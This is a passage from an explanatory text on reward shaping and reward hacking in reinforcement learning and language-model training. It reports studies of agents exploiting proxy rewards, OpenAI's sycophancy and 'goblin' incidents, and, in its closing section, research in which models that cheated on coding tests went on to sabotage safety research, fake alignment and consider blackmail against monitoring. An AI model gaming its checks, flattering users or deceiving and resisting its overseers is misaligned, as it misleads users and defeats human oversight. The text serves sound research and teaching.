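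However, the refined functions also benefited from better instructions, because during refinement the language model received a list of common mistakes that it had not seen for its first attempt. When the researchers removed the list and the warnings and sent only the training results, success fell to 68.6 per cent on the first task and 11.5 per cent on the second. With the list but no specific warnings, success was 87.6 and 70.7 per cent, and the remaining gap to full refinement was not statistically significant.

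A fairer test gave the language model the full instructions from the start. It compared first attempts with refined functions for three language models on two tasks. Refinement changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six changes was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the benefit may therefore come from describing the interface fully and listing common mistakes before the model writes any code.

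The automatic warnings also failed on simulated running and hopping. These tasks had no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and flagged every high reward as possible reward hacking. The language model responded by removing useful parts of its reward functions. On the hopping task, agents averaged a return of 525 after refinement, compared with 882 for agents trained on the standard reward for the same total number of episodes.

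### Judging progress on task reward

Training reward is a poor measure of progress because it can rise while the agent gets worse at the task, as when a streak bonus makes the agent switch from the hard job to the easy one. It can also fall while the agent improves if the designer is phasing out a bonus. A designer comparing several bonuses also needs a common measure, because each bonus changes training reward by a different amount.

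Even when designers measure task reward, trial and error can lead them to a reward that works only in their own set-up. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then studied the consequences in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. A reward function for this task has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

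Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' scores. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean the same order). Rankings also differed between algorithms. Across 107 functions written by experts, the correlation was 0.25 between PPO and A2C but −0.04 between PPO and double DQN. In a repeated test, one function led to an average total score of about 139,000 with double DQN but 15,000 with A2C.

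In the ComputerAgent experiment, a streak bonus helped DQN more than PPO or A2C. If the researchers chose the size of the bonus by trying it on DQN, that choice could partly explain DQN's larger gain. A fair comparison would tune the bonus separately for each algorithm.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, to design a reward for the grid world within an hour. Nearly all added extra reward, although the available algorithms could learn from the task reward alone. In 53 per cent of cases, the reward made the wrong behaviour optimal for at least some positions of the food and water.

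The most common cause was that participants rated each situation by how good it seemed, without considering how reward adds up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. With these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent collects 0.3 at almost every step without looking for food.

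Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts, 15 had overfitted by the study's definition, meaning that one of their earlier functions had done better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The definition required a difference of only four steps per 200-step episode, so some cases may have been minor. The study also used a single grid world, and more complex tasks could give different rates of overfitting.

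Designers can reduce overfitting by testing a reward in conditions that were not used to choose it. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes such a procedure for an automated search over novelty rewards. The program trains agents with every candidate on two tasks, retests the best three from each search method with new random seeds, and makes a final choice before testing it on a third task. A designer tuning a streak bonus by hand could likewise set aside one task and some random seeds until the bonus size is final.

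## Extra reward terms in language model training

Developers also add extra reward when they train language models with reinforcement learning, because the task reward is sparse on hard problems. The model receives a prompt, such as a maths problem, and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A checking program then gives a task reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so almost every answer to a hard problem earns 0. Developers commonly add small rewards for the right format, a suitable length, successful use of tools, or correct intermediate steps.

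### Comparing answers with their group

Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a policy-gradient method without a learned critic. The program samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of four answers is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. The program applies each answer's advantage to every token in that answer, including those that did not help.

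If all four answers fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts fails all four 81 per cent of the time. Groups of 16 would reduce this to 44 per cent, but each group would take four times as much computation to generate.

*SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in training a voice agent for customer service. The agent listens to a simulated caller, uses software tools to look up and change records in a database, and replies in speech. It earns a reward of 1 only if it meets every requirement of the task, such as leaving the database in the correct state. With this reward alone, all four conversations earned the same reward in 84 per cent of groups of four, so the agent learned nothing from those groups.

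Fan and colleagues therefore added 0.1 for each tool call that worked and subtracted 0.1 for each one that failed. In their example, four failed conversations all earn 0 without the bonus but 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10 with it. The mean is then 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.148.

| Failed conversation | Reward without bonus | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.18 |
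| Second | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −1.52 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.17 |

None of the four callers got what they needed, so the agent is learning only from the bonus here. The update makes the first conversation more likely because more of its tool calls worked. This helps with the task only if conversations with more working tool calls tend to be closer to success.

Making the bonus smaller would not weaken this effect. With 0.001 per call instead of 0.1, the rewards and their standard deviation would be a hundred times smaller, so the advantages would stay the same. If the group contains a success, that success still outweighs a small bonus. If the second conversation had succeeded, its reward would have been 0.90 and its advantage 1.69, while the first conversation's advantage would have dropped to −0.24. When all four succeed, however, the bonus again determines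 the ranking, and the agent learns to prefer the successes with the most working tool calls, whether or not it needed those calls.

Potential-based shaping would not have solved the problem. It adds the same total to every answer to a prompt, so subtracting the group mean removes that total. Fan and colleagues calculate a separate return for each turn of the conversation, but even then a potential would act only as a baseline. They acknowledge that their bonus is not potential-based, so it could change the best policy.

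With the bonus, 99.6 per cent of groups had differing rewards. Fan and colleagues then tested the trained agent on τ-Voice, a benchmark that uses the same set of tasks with a different simulated caller, different voices and telephone-quality sound. The overall success rate rose from 24 to 53 per cent, with increases from 24 to 62 per cent on airline tasks, from 45 to 73 on retail tasks and from 4 to 24 on telecoms tasks. The share of tasks in which the agent made unauthorised changes to records fell from 23 to 10 per cent.

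These figures compare the trained agent with the untrained one. An agent trained without the bonus would still have learned from 16 per cent of its groups, but Fan and colleagues give no benchmark score for such an agent, so the bonus's share of the improvement is unknown.

The bonus could also have encouraged the agent to keep making unnecessary lookups. A conversation can last 50 steps, and a successful lookup earns 0.1 even if the agent does not need the information. An agent that made 49 lookups and failed the task would earn 4.9 before discounting, compared with 1.5 for solving the task with five tool calls. The trained agent did not develop this behaviour. On τ-Voice, its average number of turns fell from 26 to 24, and it used 5 per cent fewer tokens per task.

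### Format and length

A checking program has to find the final answer before marking it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a model may solve a maths problem correctly but write the answer in a form that the program does not recognise. Many developers therefore reward the format as well. In *Guided-RLVR* (2026), the model has to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward is a weighted sum of a correctness score and a format score, with a penalty for any text after the closing tag. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) weights correctness at 0.9 and format at 0.1.

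Under GRPO, even a format reward with a weight of 0.1 can have a large effect on hard problems. Suppose a group contains eight wrong answers, four of them in the right format. The well-formatted answers get an advantage of 1 and the others get −1, just as if four answers had been right and four wrong. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) analyses the gradient of a general training objective and similarly concludes that a format reward invites reward hacking on problems that are hard to solve but whose format is easy to follow.

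Once every answer in a group has the right format, they all receive the same extra 0.1, which disappears when the program subtracts the mean. A bonus for tool calls can keep growing, because the agent can always make another call.

But a format reward can do harm before it reaches its limit if useful behaviour makes formatting errors more likely. *FrameThinker* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about long videos and can take actions, such as selecting frames to examine, before it answers. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model soon stopped taking actions. Guessing straight away reliably earned the format reward, whereas a badly formatted action would earn nothing.

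For example, suppose a guess is right 25 per cent of the time. If the model takes actions first, it makes a format error 40 per cent of the time and otherwise answers correctly half the time. With an accuracy reward of 1 and a format reward of f, the averages are:

guess at once: f + 0.25

take actions: 0.6(f + 0.5)

Guessing earns more once f is above 0.125. The extra reward then favours the safer option, as a streak bonus does when an agent can choose between an easy job and a hard one. *FrameThinker* removed the format reward. The model still had a reason to get the format right, because a malformed action ended the attempt and lost it any chance of the accuracy reward.

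*Guided-RLVR* includes an optional penalty for excessively long answers. Such a penalty favours shorter answers as intended when every answer in a group is correct, but when all of them are wrong, it favours the shortest one, which may be the one in which the model gave up first. Starting the penalty only beyond a generous limit reduces this risk, because most wrong answers then incur no penalty. A designer could also apply it only to correct answers.

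### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

A process reward model is a second model that scores each step of an answer. Its scores help the model being trained learn from wrong answers, but their effect depends on how the algorithm combines them. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual method of adding up the scores with using the lowest score.

Suppose a problem takes three steps to solve. One answer contains only those steps. Another has four accurate steps that restate the question and describe a plan, followed by a mistake.

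| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Padded and wrong | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, −0.8 | 2.8 | −0.8 |

The padded answer has a higher sum because every harmless step adds 0.9, but it has a lower minimum than the correct answer, and more padding cannot raise that minimum.

The two methods also assign credit differently within an answer. With the sum and no discounting, the steps of the padded answer have returns of 2.8, 1.9, 1.0, 0.1 and −0.8, so before any baseline is subtracted, the update encourages the padding and discourages only the attempt at a solution. A model trained this way can learn to discuss a problem without trying to solve it, as Cheng and colleagues observed. With the minimum, all five steps have a return of −0.8. Any steps after the worst one would have a return of 0, since they did not lead to it.

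Cheng and colleagues implement the minimum without changing the learning algorithm. They multiply each score by a weight that is close to 1 for the lowest score and close to 0 for the rest, then add the results as usual.

In their tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small language model specialised in maths, training with the sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five maths benchmarks was about 30 per cent, down from 39.5 per cent before training. Training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached a given accuracy in about 30 per cent of the steps needed with a reward only for correct final answers.

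The methods differed less in their final scores than in their speed. The individual benchmark scores average 48.3 per cent both for training on step scores alone and for training on final answers alone, though the paper reports 49.3 for step scores. Combining the two, with known answers for a tenth of the problems, gave an average of 53.3 per cent. Nearly all of that advantage comes from one 40-question test, on which the combination scored 82.5 per cent and the other two methods each scored 60. On the other four benchmarks, all three methods averaged between 45 and 46 per cent.

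Taking the minimum also encourages the language model to write fewer steps, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. If the process reward model wrongly gives a low score to 5 per cent of good steps, a three-step answer contains such an error 14 per cent of the time and a ten-step answer 40 per cent of the time.

Some of the models did end up writing very few steps, though Cheng and colleagues give other causes. In one version, the program subtracted an average step score from every step, so answers with more steps lost more, and the model learned to write its whole answer as one very long step. In another, after 270 training steps with the minimum, the model began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it processes text from left to right and could not detect that no solution would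 follow. Rewarding correct final answers on some of the problems reduced this behaviour.

Checking final answers does not prevent every failure. In a run with doubled step rewards, a related model began to produce long, repetitive answers that the checking program still marked as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving no reward to answers flagged by a repetition detector, but this helped little because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

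### Checking proof steps with Lean

In formal mathematics, a program can check each step exactly, so the designer does not need a process reward model. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in its own language. Such a proof consists of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, score each tactic as follows:

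| Tactic | Score |
|---|---|
| Any tactic in a complete, correct proof | 1 |
| Tactic before the first error in a failed proof | −0.05 |
| First tactic with an error, and every tactic after it | −0.1 |

The program subtracts the group's success rate from each score and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. This token is usually the tactic's name, so it determines the direction of the step.

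Suppose all the proofs in a group fail, and one has five tactics, with the first error in the third. The ordinary advantages are all 0, and the five tactics receive −0.05, −0.05, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The model becomes less likely to repeat any of them, but the penalty on the first two is half as large. Extra valid steps earn nothing in a failed proof, so this design does not reward padding one. Kim and Yun also do not divide the tactic scores by their standard deviation, so small scores, unlike the tool bonuses in SpeechGym, have a small effect.

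Kim and Yun explain their design with an idealised potential, the probability that the model will complete a valid proof from its current position. They assume that a proof can never recover from an error. If a proof takes four tactics and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8, the potential starts at 0.8⁴, or 0.41. It rises to 0.51, 0.64, 0.80 and 1 as the tactics succeed. If the third tactic fails, the potential drops from 0.64 to 0 and stays there.

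This pattern closely resembles a streak bonus. The potential rises by 0.10, 0.13, 0.16 and 0.20, and each increase is 1.25 times the one before, as in a geometric streak bonus with c = 1.25. Unlike with an ordinary streak bonus, the model loses everything it gained during the run if it makes an error, and it cannot start a new run within the same proof.

Without discounting, the changes in potential add up to 0.59 for a successful proof and −0.41 for a failed one. The difference is 1, the same as the task reward for a valid proof. The usual rule requires the potential to be zero at the end of an episode. Breaking that rule does no harm here because it only doubles the difference in reward between success and failure.

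The scores Kim and Yun use roughly approximate this potential. They do not grow during an error-free run. The same opening tactic scores 1 if the proof later succeeds and −0.05 if it later fails, whereas a true potential depends only on the position reached so far. Kim and Yun point out that for any single proof, some potential has changes that match the scores, but this is true of any sequence of rewards. They do not claim that their method preserves the best policy.

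The table shows the percentage of theorems that one of their models, STP-Lean, could prove within 64 attempts on two benchmarks.

| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7 | 19.1 |
| Reward for complete proofs only | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8 | 17.9 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 |
| Both, with −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 58.7 | 18.1 |
| Both, without extending the first error to later tactics | 58.2 | 18.3 |

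Adding tactic scores to the reward for complete proofs raised the MiniF2F result by 1.3 percentage points, or about three of its 244 problems, and did not change the ProofNet result. With 32 attempts, the gains were 1.4 points on MiniF2F and 1.2 on ProofNet. The standard deviations are mostly between 0.3 and 1 point, so these small gains are somewhat uncertain.

The fifth row is the closest test of the streak-like part of the design, because it removes the milder treatment of tactics before the first error. Removing it lowered the scores by 0.5 and 0.9 points. With 32 attempts, however, the MiniF2F score rose by 0.6 points and the ProofNet score fell by 1 point. These results are weak evidence that favouring error-free runs helps.

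Lean can check whether a step is valid but not whether it is useful. In a failed attempt at a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model applied the given equation to nine pairs of small numbers, simplified the results and then called a tactic that produced an error because it could not handle the remaining goal. The earlier steps were valid but led nowhere, and they received the same −0.05 as good steps in a failed proof would have.

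The time limit for checking proofs acted as an indirect length penalty. Kim and Yun usually allowed Lean 15 seconds per proof and counted slower ones as failures. A limit of 5 seconds gave the worst results because even fairly simple proofs often exceeded it. Limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes did better than 30, which Kim and Yun attribute to the model learning to write shorter proofs. But tactics in a proof that ran out of time scored 0, while those in a proof that Lean rejected scored −0.05 or −0.1. The model therefore had a small incentive to write proofs too slow to check. The average length of its proofs stayed stable during training, which suggests that it did not exploit this.

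### Estimating progress on websites

Most tasks have no equivalent of Lean. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to estimate the progress of an agent that operates websites. A larger language model first divides each task into subgoals. In successful attempts, progress is counted as rising evenly from one completed subgoal to the next. If an agent completes the first of three subgoals at step 2 and the second at step 4, its progress is 1/3 at step 2, 1/2 at step 3 and 2/3 at step 4. The estimator learns to predict these values, and the agent receives an extra reward of α times each change in the estimate.

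This resembles potential-based shaping, but the estimate does not return to zero when the attempt ends. An agent that completes two of three subgoals and then fails keeps a reward of about 0.67α.

The subgoals are imperfect. In a validation test, only 60 per cent of successful attempts had completed every subgoal, because agents sometimes found another route. About 21 per cent of the attempts that completed every subgoal failed the task.

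This method raised the success rate of Gemma3-12B, an open language model, from 6.4 to 43.0 per cent on a set of web tasks. The previous best open model had scored 38.4 per cent. The 6.4 per cent figure is from before reinforcement learning, so the increase reflects the whole training method and not just the progress reward.

### Side effects in ChatGPT

OpenAI has described two cases in which extra reward contributed to unwanted behaviour in ChatGPT. In the first, an April 2025 update made the GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often identifies a real mistake, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree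 with them.

The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the primary reward is 0.2 higher for a frank answer than for a flattering one, and two new signals are each 0.12 higher for the flattering answer. The frank answer still leads by 0.08 if only one of the new signals is added, but the flattering answer leads by 0.04 if both are.

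OpenAI's tests did not detect the problem before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy. Users in small trials seemed to like the new model, but these trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they shared a weakness with the new reward signal. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

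The second case involved a reward for style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and the use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Investigators later traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which was meant to be playful. It accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, so the rate of mentions per response was about 78 times as high with it as without it.

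OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward for the intended style. Investigators compared answers to the same problems and found that, in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without. Nobody had intended to reward these words, but they appeared in the kind of playful writing that the reward favoured.

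The habit spread beyond the personality that had been rewarded for it. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions as in answers written with them. OpenAI also found many of these words in the examples it used for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. Earlier models had written some of these samples, so a habit they learned through reinforcement learning could pass to later models by imitation.

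This made the habit hard to remove. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the investigators found the cause. It used creature words even more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, telling the model to avoid these words.

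## Shaping terms as proxies under stronger optimisation and in new situations

ChatGPT's goblins turned up even in answers where no reward favoured them, whereas the boat in CoastRunners circled its lagoon because circling scored more than racing. People often call both of these reward hacking, but they are evidence for different claims about a proxy. Three such claims need different kinds of evidence:

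- The optimum has changed. A designer can show this by comparing the training returns of two behaviours, without training an agent.
- The gap between proxy and task widens as optimisation gets stronger. Showing this takes a series of agents that differ in size or training time, each scored on both rewards.
- The trained agent pursues the proxy even where the proxy earns nothing. Showing this takes a test in a new situation, where the proxy and the task call for different actions.

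### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. In symbols, there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner gets 1 instead of 2, so this pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom, it never ranks a set of clean rooms above one that is worth more to the owner. The robot may skip the kitchen, but skipping it doesn't increase the proxy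 reward.

The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90 per cent of the time. The proxy reward is 1 for the first and 0.9 for the second, but their values to the owner are 1 and 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Small changes in the action probabilities can shift these frequencies in any possible direction, and unless the two sets of weights agree, some direction raises one sum and lowers the other. The result still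 holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.

A shaping term can make a reward hackable without changing the best policy. In the corridor with a one-way gate, a flat bonus of 0.3 for moving from A to B did not change the best policy. But a robot that enters B at once and stays there forever earns 0.3, while one that waits 30 moves in A before going to the door earns only about 0.05, so the bonus has reversed the order of these two bad policies.

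The loss can also be tiny, as it was with the streak bonus of β = 0.01 in the choice between an easy and a hard job. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to cause hacking.

### Stronger agents and sudden drops

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic test of whether stronger agents exploit a flawed reward more. They built nine proxies in four simulations, trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward, which expressed the intended goal. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The table shows how the results changed as the networks grew.

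| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Drop was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic policy | Health cost given too little weight | No | No |
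| Pandemic policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Smooth movement given too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |

In the speed example, the agent controlled self-driving cars that had to join a busy highway from a side road. Small networks let them merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the cars on the side road. The many highway cars then kept their speed, so the average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because the stopped cars never arrived.

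The count of five depends on how some cases are classified. In the insulin case, larger networks gave patients safer but more expensive treatment, which is worse only for a patient whose main concern is cost. In Riverraid with the smoothness proxy, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training did.

With a streak bonus, a small gain in skill can cause a sudden drop in task reward. Suppose an agent with β = 0.01 always takes whichever of the two earlier jobs earns it more on average, including the bonus, and succeeds at the hard job 60 per cent of the time. When it succeeds at the easy job 96 per cent of the time, always taking the easy job earns 1.190 and always taking the hard job earns 1.209, so it takes the hard job. At 97 per cent, the easy job earns 1.284, so the agent switches to it and its average task reward falls from 1.2 to 0.97.

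The gap between the two rewards can widen without any hacking. With a streak bonus of β = 0.1 and v = 1, it grows from 0.05 to 0.81 simply because an agent's success rate improves from 50 to 90 per cent. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) instead looks for steps at which the proxy rises while separately measured task performance falls, and warns that the size of the gap depends on the units.

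Later studies give a more mixed picture than Pan and colleagues did. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found another threshold in one environment, where only language models above a certain size hacked the reward. Those models could also predict what the evaluator would accept. But *SpecBench* (2026), which compared coding agents on public and hidden tests, found that stronger models had smaller gaps between the two, though even the best had some gap. Nearly all the models passed the public tests, and the stronger ones more often passed the hidden tests too.

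These results are compatible because *SpecBench* compared different models rather than training one model increasingly hard on a single proxy. Greater ability can make both honest solutions and exploits easier to find. The gap should widen when only a strong agent can find the exploit and the exploit earns more than an honest solution.

A designer could stop training before the task reward falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a common pattern in which the true reward first rises and then falls, and derives a stopping rule from a limit on how much the proxy and the true reward can differ. The rule stops training before any true reward within that limit could fall, so training may end while the actual true reward is still rising.

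### Why a correlation breaks down

Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between proxy and true reward in the first 1 per cent of training and again when the agent's proxy reward was highest. The correlation was lower in trained agents but usually still high, even where the true reward had fallen. They calculated it across repeated runs of one policy, so it can be positive within each policy even when the proxy ranks two policies in the wrong order.

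*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Under the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

Average speed passes this test, because human drivers who go faster usually arrive sooner. They hardly ever park on a side road indefinitely, so their driving gives almost no evidence of what happens when they do. Training leads the agent to this rare behaviour because it has a high proxy reward.

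In a simplified example, every step of an agent's work is one of three kinds:

| Kind of step | Proxy reward | Task reward | Share under starting policy | Share under trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| Useful work | 1 | 1 | 39.9% | 10% |
| Repeating a trick | 2 | 0 | 0.1% | 90% |

The correlation is 0.99 under the starting policy, because the trick is so rare, and −1 under the trained policy. Training raises the average proxy reward from 0.40 to 1.90 and lowers the average task reward from 0.40 to 0.10.

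Laidlaw and colleagues proved a limit on this kind of damage. If r is the correlation under the base policy, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy, then

(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy reward)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Here χ² measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. Each state-action pair has a ratio, which is its share of visits under the new policy divided by its share under the base policy. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1. The new policy must visit only state-action pairs that the base policy also visits.

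In the example, χ² is about 809, mostly because the trick has become 900 times as common. The task reward can fall by at most 0.61 standard deviations according to the formula, and it falls by almost exactly that much. If the agent had instead replaced two thirds of its waiting with useful work, χ² would be 0.67, and the task reward would be guaranteed to rise by at least 0.71 standard deviations.

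Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for large values of χ² during training. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
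| Watering tomatoes (grid world) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

These results use the best penalty weight for each environment. A designer who cannot measure the true reward would have to choose the weight another way.

Penalising changes in action probabilities, instead of changes in visits, did not help with insulin dosing. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at every step chooses nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's blood sugar gradually drifts out of the healthy range. Pan and colleagues had similar trouble when they tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their action probabilities with those of a trusted policy. Each of their three detectors scored below 60 per cent on at least one of five tasks, where guessing scores 50 per cent.

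The penalty is hard to use with the sparse-reward tasks that shaping terms are meant for. A robot that moves at random through the large building almost never reaches the door, so its experience contains too little task reward to estimate a correlation. Keeping it close to random movement would also stop it from learning the route. The method suits agents that start from a competent policy, such as a language model that already writes reasonable answers.

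### Keys that the agents did not need

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with PPO agents in mazes that contained keys and locked chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while picking up a key earned nothing.

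In the training mazes there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agents, without further training, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and fetching them delayed the reward. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying.

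The reward in this experiment was correct and included no shaping term. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learned to seek keys partly because this goal gave more frequent feedback than opening chests and led to nearly the same behaviour in the training mazes.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same game to work out what an explicit reward for keys would do. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that maximised reward for both would collect keys somewhat too early but still open chests. In most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, it would make long detours for keys. A designer who tested a key bonus only where keys were scarce could easily miss these detours.

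Such detours would have a different cause from those that Langosco and colleagues observed. With a key bonus, the extra keys would earn training reward, so the bonus would have changed the optimal behaviour in the new mazes. The agents that Langosco and colleagues studied had no such bonus, and they scored poorly even on the reward they were trained on. A designer can tell the two cases apart by adding up the training reward, including any shaping terms, that the agent earns in the new situation.

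In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the length of training episodes had a similar effect. Agents received a reward of 1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster, and could collect shields for protection. In episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so shields were useful throughout. In longer tests, an agent trained on these short episodes often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

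More varied training can make the failure less common. Langosco and colleagues trained other agents on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Saying that an agent has a single goal may also be misleading. In the coin game, the critic gave the highest value to positions beside the end wall, where the coin had been during training. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it every one of the 114 times it got there.

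### Wider misbehaviour after reward hacking

Learning to exploit a reward might also affect behaviour that has little to do with the original task. Anthropic published evidence of this in November 2025. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), language models in the study learned to cheat on coding tasks and then sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from cheating to other bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

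Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran, and the prompt hinted at such tricks. They combined ten measures of misbehaviour into one score. These included whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being introduced, and whether it would frame a colleague for breaking the law. The score rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

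The effect depended on how the training prompt described cheating. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still cheated, but its misbehaviour score stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also tried to convey a similar message before training, using about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model then described cheating favourably, but its final misbehaviour scores were 0.37 to 0.55, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 of models that had cheated without that prompt or the documents. The documents themselves had caused some of the misbehaviour, but the scores were still higher when the researchers excluded the test on which that misbehaviour had appeared.

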